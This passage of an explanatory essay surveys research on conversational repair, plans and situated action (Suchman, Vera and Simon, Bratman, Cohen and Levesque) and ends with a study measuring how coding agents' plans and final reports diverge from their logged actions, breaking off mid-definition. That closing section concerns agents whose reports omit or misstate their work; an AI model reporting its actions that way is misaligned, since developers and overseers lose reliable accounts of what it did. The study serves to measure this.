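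Part of the imbalance therefore follows from the order in which people get to speak, even if nobody minds correcting or being corrected. That order does not explain why Ben, once it is his turn, so often asks a question instead of supplying the answer. He may be tactful, or he may not know who has moved to Leeds. Moerman (1977), in *The preference for self-correction in a Tai conversational corpus*, found a preference in Thai similar to the one in English.

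Speakers often discover a misunderstanding only when the listener replies. If Anna asks whether Ben is going on Saturday and he answers that the wedding is in June, she can tell that he has the wrong event in mind and say she meant the market. Conversation analysts call this third position repair, because the correction comes after the misunderstood question and the reply that revealed the misunderstanding. It is the most common kind of repair that begins after the listener's reply.

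In *Repair after Next Turn* (1992), Schegloff argued that this arrangement protects intersubjectivity, the sharing of a common world. Earlier sociologists had mostly explained how people come to see a situation alike by the meanings or symbols they already share, but Schegloff pointed to the organisation of conversation. Participants routinely show how they understand one another by taking their turns, and the same sequence of turns lets them notice and correct misunderstandings. They therefore do not need to confirm beforehand that they agree about everything relevant.

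Schegloff called repair after the next turn the last structurally provided defence of intersubjectivity. If Anna lets the remark about the wedding go, the following turns will respond to that remark, and no later turn is a routine place to correct the error. People can still return to it. *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* (Ekberg, 2012) analyses a rare case in which the participants did so after not resolving the trouble in any of the usual positions. The case contradicts Schegloff's claim only if "last" means the last chance of any kind, rather than the last routine opportunity.

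Repair also depends on some shared background. Anna recognises Ben's reply as a misunderstanding because she knows that weddings, like markets, take place on Saturdays. Somebody without that knowledge might have found the reply baffling. Schegloff's argument implies only that people need less in common before they start talking.

### How often people need repair

Most of the early work on repair used English recordings. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared informal conversations among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families. They filmed speakers of Dutch, English, Icelandic, Italian, Russian, Mandarin and Lao, along with Cha'palaa in Ecuador, Siwu in Ghana, Murrinh-Patha in northern Australia and Yélî Dnye in Island Melanesia. The twelfth language was Argentine Sign Language. In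 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases in which someone other than the speaker started a repair:

48.5 hours × 60 ÷ 2,053 ≈ 1.4 minutes per case

In 95 per cent of cases, little more than four minutes had passed since the previous one.

In all twelve languages, people used the same three ways of starting a repair, which made up 92 per cent of cases on average. They asked an open question such as "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong; asked about one part, as in "Who?"; or offered their own version for the speaker to confirm, as in "She had a boy?" Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that people chose the open question 39 per cent of the time when there was no particular source of difficulty. The estimate rose to 78 per cent if noise had occurred during the original remark, and to 76 per cent if the listener had been busy with something else.

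When listeners had trouble understanding a remark, they tended to ask the most specific question they could. "Huh?" takes the least effort to say, but it usually makes the speaker repeat the whole remark, while "Who?" needs only a name in reply. The specific question takes slightly more effort from the listener and considerably less from the speaker. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble, in every language studied.

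The rate of one every 1.4 minutes applies only to repair that the listener starts. Speakers repair their own talk more often, so the total must be higher. Strangers or colleagues may also behave differently from relatives eating together. Twelve languages are a small part of the world's several thousand, although the researchers chose very different ones and allowed for language families in their statistics. The rate also doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other, because it includes some cases of bad hearing and leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

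### Misunderstandings that nobody repairs

The linguist John Gumperz observed in 1982 that people often leave an encounter convinced that it went very well and only later discover that they disagree about what was said. For example, a brother and sister might agree to "split" the cost of their mother's party. He means half each, and she means in proportion to what they earn. Neither says anything that reveals the difference, so they part on good terms and have no reason to start a repair until the bill comes.

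People also leave some doubts alone on purpose, which Garfinkel called "let it pass". Agre, whose view of context came from Garfinkel, added that if two people have slightly different things in mind and this causes no trouble, they will probably never mention it. When a conversation contains no repair, the parties may have understood each other, or they may not have noticed a difference or cared about it. Their satisfaction doesn't help much in deciding which happened, because the students in the counsellor experiment were satisfied too.

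A conversation analyst can reply that understanding only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, and that it was good enough on the day of the conversation. This is reasonable if the purpose was to get through a pleasant phone call. But the brother and sister were also trying to settle who would pay, and when the bill arrives they will say that they had misunderstood each other all along. If they are right, what people display in their turns is good evidence of understanding but not the same thing.

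Cognitive theorists object instead that to correct Ben about Saturday, Anna has to infer from his reply what he thought she meant and notice that it differs from what she did mean. Repair therefore seems to require the very reasoning about other people's minds that it was supposed to make unnecessary. Dingemanse and colleagues, whose work builds directly on conversation analysis, also list among the foundations of repair a full "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of how other people's knowledge and understanding differ from one's own.

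Eisenmann and colleagues reject this way of putting it. In their view, nobody can read another person's mind, and what matters is whether the exchange has an order that the participants can recognise and use. But a cognitive theorist can also reject mind-reading and say that people infer intentions from evidence, and that a next turn is some of the best evidence they get. The two accounts then fit together quite well, because participants reason from the evidence in the sequence of turns.

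The cross-linguistic study doesn't show how much of this reasoning each repair needs, because it measured what people said and not how they arrived at it. Different repairs probably need different amounts. Someone can say "Huh?" knowing only that he missed something, but to ask "She had a boy?" he needs a guess about what the speaker was telling him. Anna's repair takes still more reasoning, because she has to compare Ben's reading of her question with what she meant. Her meaning must have been definite enough to rule out the wedding, but she could rule it out without having decided whether "going" meant for the whole morning or just to buy cheese.

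## Can an intention be written down in advance?

Anna could correct Ben about Saturday because she knew, at least roughly, what she had meant. Researchers who built planning programs made a stronger assumption, that a person who acts or speaks is carrying out a plan, and that understanding the person means working out what the plan is. If so, a designer could write the intention down in advance as a goal and the steps towards it. Most researchers on language-processing programs had worked on this assumption since the mid-1970s, and Suchman set out to dispute it.

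### Understanding a speaker by recovering a plan

James Allen and Raymond Perrault published an influential version in 1980. Their program plays the clerk at a railway information booth. A passenger asks, "When does the Montreal train leave?", and the clerk replies that it leaves at 3.15 from gate 7, although the passenger did not ask about the gate. To produce this reply, the program looks for a plan that would explain the question, using rules such as these:

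- If the passenger wants P, and P is a precondition of action a, then the passenger may want to do a.
- If the passenger wants to do a, and E is an effect of a, then the passenger may want E.

The program starts from the passenger's wish to know the departure time. Someone who knows the time can be at the train when it leaves, which is a precondition of boarding. The program also works backward from the two goals that the model treats as likely for people at the booth, boarding a train and meeting one. It scores the resulting incomplete plans and continues with the most promising. Once it has selected boarding as the goal, it checks for obstacles. A passenger who does not know the gate cannot board, so the reply includes the gate. The same method can handle sentence fragments such as "The 3.15 train to Windsor?"

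This approach treats remarks as actions that a speaker can plan like any other. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts*, took the idea from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, and combined it with Paul Grice's view that communication depends on the hearer recognising what the speaker intends. Someone who says "My toe is turning blue" has told the hearer to get off it only if the hearer sees that the remark was meant to have that effect. In a simplified form, a request looks like this:

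request(S, H, a)
preconditions: S wants H to do a, and S believes that H can do a
effect: H believes that S wants H to do a

S is the speaker, H is the hearer, and a is the requested action. The effect is a change in what H believes about S, whether or not H does a.

Planning researchers expected plans to run into problems. Shakey, the robot that STRIPS steered, had a second program, PLANEX, to monitor the plan as it was carried out. Suchman explains that PLANEX treated each step as having gone to plan, but added a margin of error to its estimate of the robot's position. When the accumulated error became large enough, the program used a camera to check where Shakey was. A later system, NOAH, gave a person instructions and asked after each one whether they had done it. The program treated "yes" as confirmation that the person had understood and succeeded, and "no" as a request for more detail.

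Suchman found that writers on planning moved between two claims without saying so. One is that plans produce behaviour. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made this claim in 1960, when they wrote that a plan is, for an organism, "essentially the same as a program for a computer". The other claim is much more modest: people describe one another's actions in terms of goals and plans, which nobody in this dispute denies. The word "recognition" made it easy to move between the two, because saying that a hearer recognises a plan implies that the plan was already there.

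### What a plan leaves to the person acting

Suchman starts from an observation of Allen's. To turn on a light, a person usually flips a switch, but in a basement she may have to tighten the bulb, and in an old house she may have to hit the wall. An observer could recognise any of these as turning on the light, even if he had never seen the method before. Sociologists call the description "turning on the light" a typification, a general type that covers an indefinite range of actual cases. Allen treated this as a technical problem and designed a logical language that separates what an action achieves from how someone does it. Suchman thinks this vagueness makes such descriptions useful, because a person can say what she intends before she knows what it will take.

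A statement of intent therefore gives little information about what the person will do. Inferring intent from behaviour is no easier. In an example Suchman takes from Gumperz, one secretary asks another whether she will be there for ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. The second secretary has recognised the first one's plan. One could write a rule that a question about a colleague's movements near break time is a request to cover the office, but Gumperz thought such rules would be too narrow to cover many situations and too loose to predict what people say. A more general rule that questions can serve as requests would not mention breaks.

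Suchman then asks how a plan guides the person who has one. Planning researchers thought of a plan as a model whose parts correspond to the parts of an action, like a scale model of a DNA molecule. Suchman prefers her comparison with a map, because a traveller cannot tell from the map alone which hill on it is the hill in front of her. Someone following a plan likewise has to decide which object is "the cover" and whether what she has just done counts as closing it.

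Suchman therefore concludes that explaining actions by plans and goals restates the question of how people direct their actions. If we say that the traveller reached the village because she followed the map, we still have to explain how she matched the map to the ground as she went. People rarely notice this work because afterwards the plan seems to describe everything that happened. Suchman cites a study by Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes of eight- and nine-year-olds doing a science experiment with two identical pans of water. After one child failed with one pan and another succeeded with the other, the children began to queue for the "lucky" pan. An adult reading the instructions would say that the choice of pan was irrelevant, but this was not written in them, and the children still had to learn which of their actions were part of the experiment.

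Allen and Perrault could reply that their rules, scores and list of likely goals do explain how a hearer gets from a question to a plan. This answer works for their railway booth because the designers decided in advance that passengers either board trains or meet them. The system would therefore give directions to the gate even to a man who asked about the 3.15 because he wanted to photograph the engine. PLANEX also related its plan to the circumstances through the camera, but only to those its designers had chosen to measure. The critique is therefore strongest where nobody can list beforehand what might matter.

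Some purposeful actions seem to involve no plan, as when a driver brakes because a child has run into the road. A planning theorist can say that the driver formed a plan very quickly without being aware of it. Suchman objects that if every purposeful movement comes from a hidden plan, the theorist can no longer distinguish a deliberate action from a reflex.

### The photocopier study

Customers had told Xerox that one of its large copiers was "too complicated", which puzzled the designers. Suchman watched new users in offices for about twenty hours and was as confused as they were. She concluded that she would need video recordings. Richard Fikes, who had earlier co-written STRIPS, designed the help system for this copier that she went on to study.

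The user began by answering the system's questions about the original document and the copies she wanted. The system matched her answers to a type of job and displayed the plan for that type on a screen, a few instructions at a time. The last instruction on each screen was for an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or selecting "Start", and when the user did it, the next screen appeared. The system checked the plan from the last step backwards so it could skip instructions the user did not need.

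This often worked well. Two users who found that their page was too large for standard paper started the job again with a reduction. The cover was still closed over their document, so the program skipped the instructions for loading it and went straight to "Start". The users noticed nothing odd. Another user began to ask where a part was just as the screen changed to a picture of it. The screen changed only because the machine had finished setting its control panel, but it seemed to answer her question.

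Suchman chose tasks she had seen cause trouble, gave them to people who had never used the system and left them alone with it. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people working a machine together tell each other what they think is happening, so a researcher can hear it without asking. According to Duguid, the two men struggling with the copier in the best-known recording were a senior computational linguist at the Palo Alto centre and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Newell and Herbert Simon had written the classic account of action as problem solving.

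Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns. The first showed what the users did that the machine could not detect, including everything they said, and the second showed what it could detect. The third showed what the users could see the machine do, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for it. Only the two middle columns were available to both the users and the machine. Suchman compared the machine's view of the users to looking through a keyhole.

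In one of her cases, which she calls a false alarm, two people wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The machine could only make two-sided copies from loose sheets, so they first had to copy each page once to produce an unbound master. They had not taken in the explanation of this on an earlier screen. After they copied the first page, the screen displayed an instruction to slide the cover to the right and remove the original. One looked at the output tray and said they were supposed to have five copies but had only got one. The other asked, "What do we do then?", and both studied the screen for a long time.

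The machine had detected that it had made a copy and was ready for the next page, so the screen kept showing the next instruction. The users were asking how to correct a mistake they hadn't made. Later they waited, thinking the machine would produce the other four copies by itself. When nothing happened for eleven seconds, one of them decided they would have to go through the whole procedure five times. A human helper who heard the remark about five copies could have explained the unbound master in one sentence.

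In a "garden path", the users do make a mistake, but the machine's response hides it. Two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The instructions were to put all the pages in the document handler, the tray that feeds originals into the copier. They put in only the first page, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. The table shows what happened, using the four columns of Suchman's transcripts.

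| Users, not detectable by the machine | Users, detectable by the machine | Machine, visible to the users | Designer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They mean to copy page one and then the others. | There is a document in the handler. | The screen tells them to press "Start". | The user has loaded all the originals. |
| One asks, "So it made four of the first?" | They have selected "Start". | Four copies come out, and the screen reports that the copies have been made. | The job is complete. |
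| She takes out page one and puts in page two. | The handler is empty, then holds a document again. | The screen tells them to remove the original. | The user has to clear the handler to finish. |

The user's question in the second row would have revealed the mistake to anyone who knew the copier. After asking it, she looked at the screen, where the message was brief enough to seem like a "yes". By the third row she was so sure of the procedure that she loaded page two before the instruction to do so appeared. When the instruction to remove the original appeared, she said that she had already moved it and put in the second. She was now waiting for the machine to copy page two, but it could not continue until she took that page out.

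One could object that the copier had too few sensors. If it had counted the pages, or prompted the users to say whether there were more, they would have avoided the second problem. Suchman grants in a footnote that a test for more than one page is easy to imagine, but expects that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. She also describes a much more successful program, WEST, which coached children playing an arithmetic game. The children made all their moves at the keyboard and the program maintained the board, so it could compare each move with the one an expert would have made. Much of the trouble with the copier may therefore have come from how little it could detect of what its users did, and a program with the same kind of plan might do well if it could detect more.

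Another of her cases is harder to blame on sensors. Two users had finished making the unbound master of a bound document and went back to make their two-sided copies. They left the job description unchanged because they were still copying a bound document overall. The program therefore told them to copy the bound document again. They tried to fool it by opening and closing part of the machine, but that didn't work. Then one suggested changing the answer to the question "Is it bound?", and the other agreed: "Not anymore." Their original statement of intent was still true of the whole task but had become false of the next step, and the program could not distinguish the two. A designer could handle this case by adding a record of completed steps, but only after learning that it can happen.

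Suchman does not say how often each problem occurred, and she chose the tasks because they were difficult. She also did not compare the system with a human helper who had only the machine's limited view of the users. That comparison would have shown how much of the difficulty was due to the limited view. The study does show that the user and the machine can be doing different things even when every step of the plan is correct and the machine follows it faithfully.

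### Did Suchman deny that people plan?

Some readers took Suchman to say that people improvise rather than plan. Duguid reports that prominent artificial intelligence theorists, including Vera and Simon, read her this way. They could then point out that people obviously do make plans and dismiss the rest of her argument.

The way Suchman wrote made this reading tempting. Her 1985 preface contrasts two navigators. A European charts a course before he sails and then tries to stay on it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, now called Chuuk, sets out towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to the island at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman writes that situated action is essentially Trukese, "however planned or unplanned", but a reader who forgets those last words sees only a contrast between people who plan and people who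 don't. Her 1987 book adds the example of a canoeist who studies rapids from above and plans a route between the rocks. Once on the water, she writes, the canoeist in effect abandons the plan and relies on skill. Critics remembered the word "abandon", although she also wrote that the plan had put the canoeist in the best position to use that skill.

According to Duguid, the 2007 edition leaves the original text almost unchanged and adds footnotes, about a hundred pages at the end, and an opening chapter in which Suchman answers her readers. In her restatement, planning is itself a situated activity. The canoeist plans on a particular riverbank, looking at particular rocks. The plan is then one of the things she uses when she acts. On this account, a plan can matter a great deal, and how people make plans and hold themselves to them is worth studying.

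This answers the charge that she denied planning, but it also makes her position harder to test. If following a plan closely is as situated as ignoring one, no observation of people planning could count against her position. One can still test whether the words of a plan determine what counts as carrying it out. The copier users all had the same instructions but understood them differently, which is evidence that the words do not determine this.

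### Intention as a commitment that can change

Philosophers and computer scientists have since described intentions in ways that are much less like the old planning programs. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987, the same year as Suchman's book. Bratman argues that people need plans because they cannot think everything through when they act, and because they must coordinate with others and with their own future selves. Their plans are usually partial. Anna may decide on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday without deciding whether to drive or take the train.

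Her decision affects her thinking before Saturday. She now has to work out how to get there. The decision also rules out some options, so when her manager offers her a Saturday shift, she refuses it without weighing the whole weekend again. The decision is fairly stable, since she would gain little from a plan that she reopened every hour, but she will reconsider if her sister falls ill. Bratman calls this commitment, and it distinguishes an intention from a wish.

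Philip Cohen, who had worked on the speech act theory with Perrault, and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's account into logic in 1990. They illustrate the problem with a household robot. Its owner asks for a beer, the robot agrees, and later it explains that it had intended to bring the beer but decided to do something else. A robot with too much commitment is no better, because it will bring the beer after the owner has stopped wanting it. Cohen and Levesque's central definition is of a persistent goal:

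P-GOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is a statement the agent wants to make true. BEL means "believes", ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and □ "always". BEFORE(A, B) means that A must happen before B. In the first part, x believes that p is false now, and in the second, x has the goal of p being true later. In the last part, x will not drop the goal until x believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of doing it and of knowing, just before, that it is about to do it. To deal with the unwanted beer, Cohen and Levesque let a goal depend on a further condition q, such as "the owner still wants this". The agent may then also drop the goal when it no longer believes q.

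Several of Suchman's objections don't apply to these theories. She criticized planning researchers for treating vagueness as a fault, but Bratman treats partial plans as normal and explains why they are useful. She also objected to the idea that a plan controls each movement like a program. In these theories, an intention shapes further thinking and leaves the details until later. An agent that intends to clear the temporary files need not have any sequence of steps in mind, and if one method fails it can look for another.

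Bratman's account also challenges Suchman's 1985 description of plans as ways of talking and reasoning about action, which people use to project it beforehand or to account for it afterwards. Anna might pack a bag on Friday night with nobody there to ask her why, and her decision on Monday seems to be part of the reason she packs it. If so, an intention is more than a description that somebody gives before or after the action. Suchman can still say that packing takes judgement that the decision did not supply, and Bratman would agree.

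Suchman's question about how a plan relates to its circumstances remains. Cohen and Levesque's definition depends on when the agent believes p. Suppose p is "the temporary files are gone". The agent has to judge whether p is true while the folder of photographs is still there, and Cohen and Levesque take that judgement as given. The users on the garden path had a persistent goal but misjudged whether they had achieved the first part of it. Cohen and Levesque could fairly answer that they were defining commitment and left perception and interpretation to others. Suchman did not explain how people relate plans to circumstances either, and called this "the outstanding problem".

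The definition also requires a p to start with. Suchman observed that people sometimes discover what they wanted only when they come across it, which is awkward for any theory that begins with a stated goal. Bratman can explain such a discovery when it fills in a partial plan, as when Anna realises on the way that she would rather stay until Monday. The discovery is harder to explain when someone starts with only a sense that the computer is a mess and recognises a good result when she sees one.

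### The dispute over the Coordinator

In 1994, the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* published an argument between Suchman and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The two had much in common. Winograd had given up on conventional artificial intelligence, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, published a book arguing that people can never make all their assumptions explicit. Duguid points out that Winograd, Flores and Suchman all owed much to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who used Martin Heidegger's ideas to criticise artificial intelligence. Dreyfus had sat on the dissertation committees of both Flores and Suchman, and Suchman had thanked Winograd for helpful discussions in her 1985 report.

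Winograd and Flores applied speech act theory to office work, which they thought consists largely of people asking others to do things and agreeing to do them. They thought it goes wrong when nobody is sure who has agreed to what. Flores's company sold an email program, the Coordinator, meant to prevent this. A user who wanted something done opened a "conversation for action" and labelled the message a request. The recipient could then choose from a menu that included promising, declining, making a counter-offer and sending a free-form reply, which committed nobody to anything. If he promised, the program tracked the date and kept the exchange open until he reported that the work was done and the requester declared herself satisfied.

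Suchman objected that the labels treat a speaker's intention as something he has already settled and only needs to declare. Suppose a manager asks for a report by Friday and an employee writes back, "I'll see what I can do." In conversation, this reply may turn out to be a promise, a polite refusal or a request for more time, depending on what each of them says next, and both may prefer to leave it open for a day. They can't leave it open if the employee has to label the reply "promise" or "decline".

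She also asked who benefits from the categories. Borrowing from Michel Foucault, she argued that a system that asks people to classify their own remarks makes them easier to monitor and discipline. She cited Harvey Sacks's observation that young people in the 1950s and 1960s called themselves "hotrodders", after the cars they rebuilt, partly to escape the adult category "teenager". It matters whether people choose their own categories or are given them by someone with power over them.

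Winograd replied that her account cast designers and managers as villains and overlooked why people want explicit categories. A small shop can keep informal accounts, but a large company needs standard ones because people who have never met have to rely on the same figures. Commitments are similar. A colleague in another city who is waiting for the report can't hear the hesitation in "I'll see what I can do", and she may suffer if it was a refusal. Winograd accepted that categories can do harm when outsiders impose them on work they don't understand. He concluded that a system's users should help design it and be able to revise its categories as their work changes.

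Winograd's and Suchman's positions are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. A promise in the Coordinator works like a signature, which creates an obligation whatever the signer was feeling. Winograd did not claim that the label captures everything the employee meant. Suchman's argument about conversation does not refute this, since people can agree to treat a label as binding. Her argument about power still applies, because an employee may not be free to choose "decline". He may click "promise" because the manager expects it, and the record will then show a firm commitment where he had serious doubts. Duguid describes something similar among the Xerox repair technicians whom the anthropologist Julian Orr studied. They often had to improvise but made it appear that they had followed the official instructions, so the company did not learn how poor the instructions were.

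Neither paper measures how the Coordinator affected its users. Christine Bullen and John Bennett interviewed users of several such programs around 1990 and found that many treated the Coordinator as ordinary email and ignored the conversation types. Suchman's supporters can take this as a sign that the categories did not fit the work. Winograd could answer that a company has not really tried his idea if it installs a program without first agreeing on what a promise means.

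## Can a theory of symbols explain situated action?

Herbert Simon and Newell had developed much of the account of action that Suchman criticised. In 1993 Simon and his colleague Alonso Vera answered her in the journal *Cognitive Science*. By then "situated action" had become a label for a loose group of writers, including Winograd and Flores, the education researchers Jean Lave and James Greeno, and several builders of robots and programs. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) took the group's central claim to be that describing people as users of symbols cannot help us understand how they deal with the world. They replied that the programs offered in support of this claim also use symbols, and that symbolic programs could already respond to changing circumstances.

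### What Vera and Simon mean by a symbol

For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern that the system containing it can compare with other such patterns, behaving differently depending on whether they are alike. The pattern must also denote something, meaning that the system can use it to access that thing, either to affect it or to be affected by it. On their account, when a person sees a cat, her perception creates a pattern in memory that denotes the animal. This pattern gives her access to what she knows about cats, and a further pattern may trigger the movements of stroking it. A symbol need not be a word, and she need not be aware of it. It can also be wrong, as when she mistakes a cushion for a cat.

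A physical symbol system is anything, brain or computer, that can store symbols, build them into larger structures, alter those structures, and convert sensory input into symbols and symbols into movement. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that these abilities are necessary and sufficient for intelligent behaviour.

Winograd and Flores had used the example of a driver who follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel. Vera and Simon explain her behaviour with a production, a rule that pairs a condition with an action:

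if the road curves to the left → turn to the left

The rule can be this short because a lot of processing happens before and after it. Her visual system has to detect the curve from the light on her retina, and "turn to the left" has to become a series of muscle contractions. She notices neither process, so her response feels direct.

Someone might object that the rule fails where the road forks, and that nobody could list every such exception. Vera and Simon answer that the rule doesn't have to mention forks, because other rules direct the driver's attention to the road she wants. They point out that Mother Hubbard could see her cupboard was bare without going through all the foods that were not in it. This is a good reply to the argument that a designer would have to write down the whole background in advance. But it relies on the rules for attention, and Vera and Simon accept that people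 and programs will act wrongly where those rules are missing.

### Programs that react to their surroundings

Their neatest demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A pile of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. One method is to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest, and then put the rest on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solver can apply the method again. A program that works like this keeps a list of unfinished goals and never has to check where the disks are, so it goes wrong if somebody else moves one.

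A second program checks the pegs for the largest disk that has not reached its destination and moves it there if the rules allow. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of those to the spare peg, and so on until it finds a legal move. After making that move, it checks the pegs again. The program is still an ordinary set of productions, but it keeps no list of goals or model of the puzzle, and it can carry on after an interruption or someone else's interference. Vera and Simon report that beginners often use something like this method and tend to move towards the first program's method as they improve.

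Larger systems combined planning with quick reactions. Phoenix fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that moved them away from an approaching fire without orders from the planner, which then reassessed its orders after receiving their new positions. Navlab, a driverless vehicle, covered a half-mile suburban route with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles an hour. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's steering kept the vehicle on the road. The network could not choose which way to turn to reach a destination, so a program with a map took over when necessary.

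According to Vera and Simon, most human plans are strategies in which each action depends on what the situation turns out to be. An expert canoeist, for example, picks a broad path through the rapids, dodges rocks as they come up and then steers back to the path. Vera and Simon thought a canoeist who was likely to have to abandon her plan would be foolish to set out. The plan's main benefit is to reduce the number of emergencies in which she has to improvise.

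Vera and Simon also examined two systems that people had presented as alternatives to planning. Rodney Brooks had built mobile robots that explored offices without any central model of their surroundings. Their lowest layer of control treated each sonar reading as a force pushing the robot away from an object, added up the forces and turned the robot accordingly. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that plays a video game where bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Pengi uses descriptions such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me", which can refer to different bees at different moments.

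Agre and Chapman thought this made Pengi's descriptions different from traditional symbols, which stand for fixed objects. Vera and Simon replied that by the same reasoning "she" and "that block" would not be symbols either. Kaplan's theory supports Vera and Simon on this point, since the description has a fixed rule for picking out a bee in each situation.

### Four replies

The same issue of the journal carried replies from several of the people Vera and Simon had criticised, who had different things to defend.

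Vera and Simon's main charge against Suchman was that she gave plans no part in causing action, and she replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). They had quoted her remark about the canoeist and, although they noticed how she qualified it, called her discussion contradictory at best. But her argument also applies to flexible strategies, because the canoeist still has to judge when a strategy's conditions hold. Vera and Simon assign this judgement to perception, which they admit researchers had simulated only with great difficulty. They and Suchman therefore agree that this judgement remains to be explained, but disagree about whether the symbolic approach will explain it.

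Agre replied in *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). In his earlier work on Pengi, he had called its descriptions "deictic representation", which identifies things by their relation to the agent and its current activity, without keeping track of which thing is which. By that account, Pengi does represent its surroundings, and the interesting question is how. Vera and Simon's definition covers both deictic representation and representation that tracks particular things, so it hides the choice between them. Telling one bee from another would not help Pengi. But an agent that represents a folder only as "the-folder-I-am-emptying" will treat the holiday photographs in it like any other files, although their owner cares about those particular photographs.

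Greeno, whose concern was education, replied with Joyce Moore in *Situativity and Symbols* (1993). He had argued in 1989 that pupils who can manipulate formulas often cannot apply them to real objects. In an often repeated story from this literature, someone who needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese measured out half a cup, spread it in a circle and cut out a quarter instead of multiplying the fractions. Vera and Simon thought that this was the familiar problem of transferring what one has learned, and that it had no bearing on whether people use symbols, because a symbol can stand for cheese as easily as for a fraction. They were right that the story does not refute them, but it raises the question of where the calculation took place, since dividing the circle of cheese replaced some of the arithmetic.

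William Clancey, who worked on expert systems, wrote the longest reply. Clancey (1993), in an article also titled *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. A map or a sentence is a symbol for the person who reads it, because she interprets it and may interpret it differently later. A biologist can also treat a stretch of DNA as a code, but the organism does not read its own DNA. Vera and Simon count both as symbols. Clancey thought that patterns in the brain are more like the DNA, because a scientist may match them with things in the world but the person whose brain it is never consults them. He accepted that symbolic programs can describe behaviour well, but denied that a good description shows how the brain produces the behaviour.

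His example is MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis. A designer can store the fact that pregnant women are more vulnerable to infection, but the person using the program still has to decide whether a patient who has missed a period counts as pregnant. Garfinkel's coders had to make the same sort of decision when they applied their written instructions.

Clancey also described AARON, a program that could produce endless different drawings of people and trees but never a crocodile, because its programmer had not given it that category. The example is less convincing now, because image generators that learn from huge collections of pictures can draw crocodiles without a programmer adding the category. Clancey's limit therefore applies to programs with hand-written categories, not to programs in general.

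### Does the definition exclude anything?

Vera and Simon called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". Clancey objected that a term broad enough for those robots also covers vending machines, cats and people, and so can't explain how they differ. The comparison with vending machines is fair, because a coin produces a signal inside the machine, the machine responds differently to different signals, and each signal stands for a coin. Vera and Simon applied the term even more broadly when they discussed connections wired into the nervous system. They said one need not think of such a connection as symbolic, but then found "every reason" to regard the nerve impulses as symbols.

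In their conclusion, Vera and Simon apply a stricter standard, under which a symbol system can handle patterns of any variety and complexity, build complex structures out of them, and store and modify those structures in memory. A vending machine cannot do this. Brooks's robots probably can't either, since Vera and Simon report that the robots do not keep information after acting on it. The rebuttal of Brooks therefore relies on a broader sense of "symbol" than the hypothesis about intelligence does. Someone can agree that the robots contain symbols in the broad sense and still doubt that intelligence requires symbols in the strict sense.

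In their defence, Vera and Simon wanted to show that situated action does not require a completely new kind of theory, and for that purpose it is enough that symbolic programs can do what its proponents describe. They could also say that particular programs supply the information that the general definition lacks. Jill Larkin's program DiBS, for example, solves problems by using the objects in view as a reminder of what to do next. If people make coffee this way, they should go wrong mainly when the equipment hides something. Of the 100 coffee-making errors Larkin recorded, 70 occurred because something important was out of sight, such as whether the pot was already full. This is evidence about how people make coffee, but the prediction follows from how DiBS uses visible objects and would not follow from the claim that DiBS is a symbol system.

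### Can the situated view be tested?

Leudar, in *Book reviews*, raised a similar difficulty for situated action. He accepted Suchman's criticism of planning but asked what explains situated actions, including how they can be rational without deliberation. He wrote that neither listing examples nor saying that "we just do it" would answer this.

Vera and Simon complained that nobody had stated precisely how acting "directly" on a situation differs from planning, so they proposed their own criteria. Someone acts situatedly if she holds no plan or elaborate set of goals in memory and responds to the world instead of to an internal model of it. Researchers can then find out when people act this way. By this definition, beginners at the Tower of Hanoi often act situatedly, and experts less so.

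Clancey rejected the criteria. He wrote that people are always situated, even in an empty dark room or dreaming in bed, because "situated" describes how the brain works, not a method of solving problems. That makes the label as hard to test as Suchman's, but his account of the brain is easier to test. Drawing on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, he proposed that perceiving and moving continuously shape each other and that the brain assembles each response afresh. He called these claims hypotheses, and evidence that the brain stores skills as fixed instructions and retrieves them unchanged would count strongly against them.

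Suchman also thought that people's actions look more planned in retrospect than they were. Researchers can test this without examining brains by comparing the plan someone stated beforehand, a record of what they did, and their own later account. Some computer programs now produce all three, which people rarely do.

### The plans and reports of coding agents

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes and tests software for a developer. It usually announces what it will do and, at the end, reports what it did. In between, it reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the surrounding software logs each action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, logs and reports from 5,851 sessions with developers working on their own projects. They sorted every planned, logged and reported action into six types: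 reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or helper agents, and everything else.

They then defined three measures:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

omission = 1 − (number of logged actions that the report refers to) / |L|

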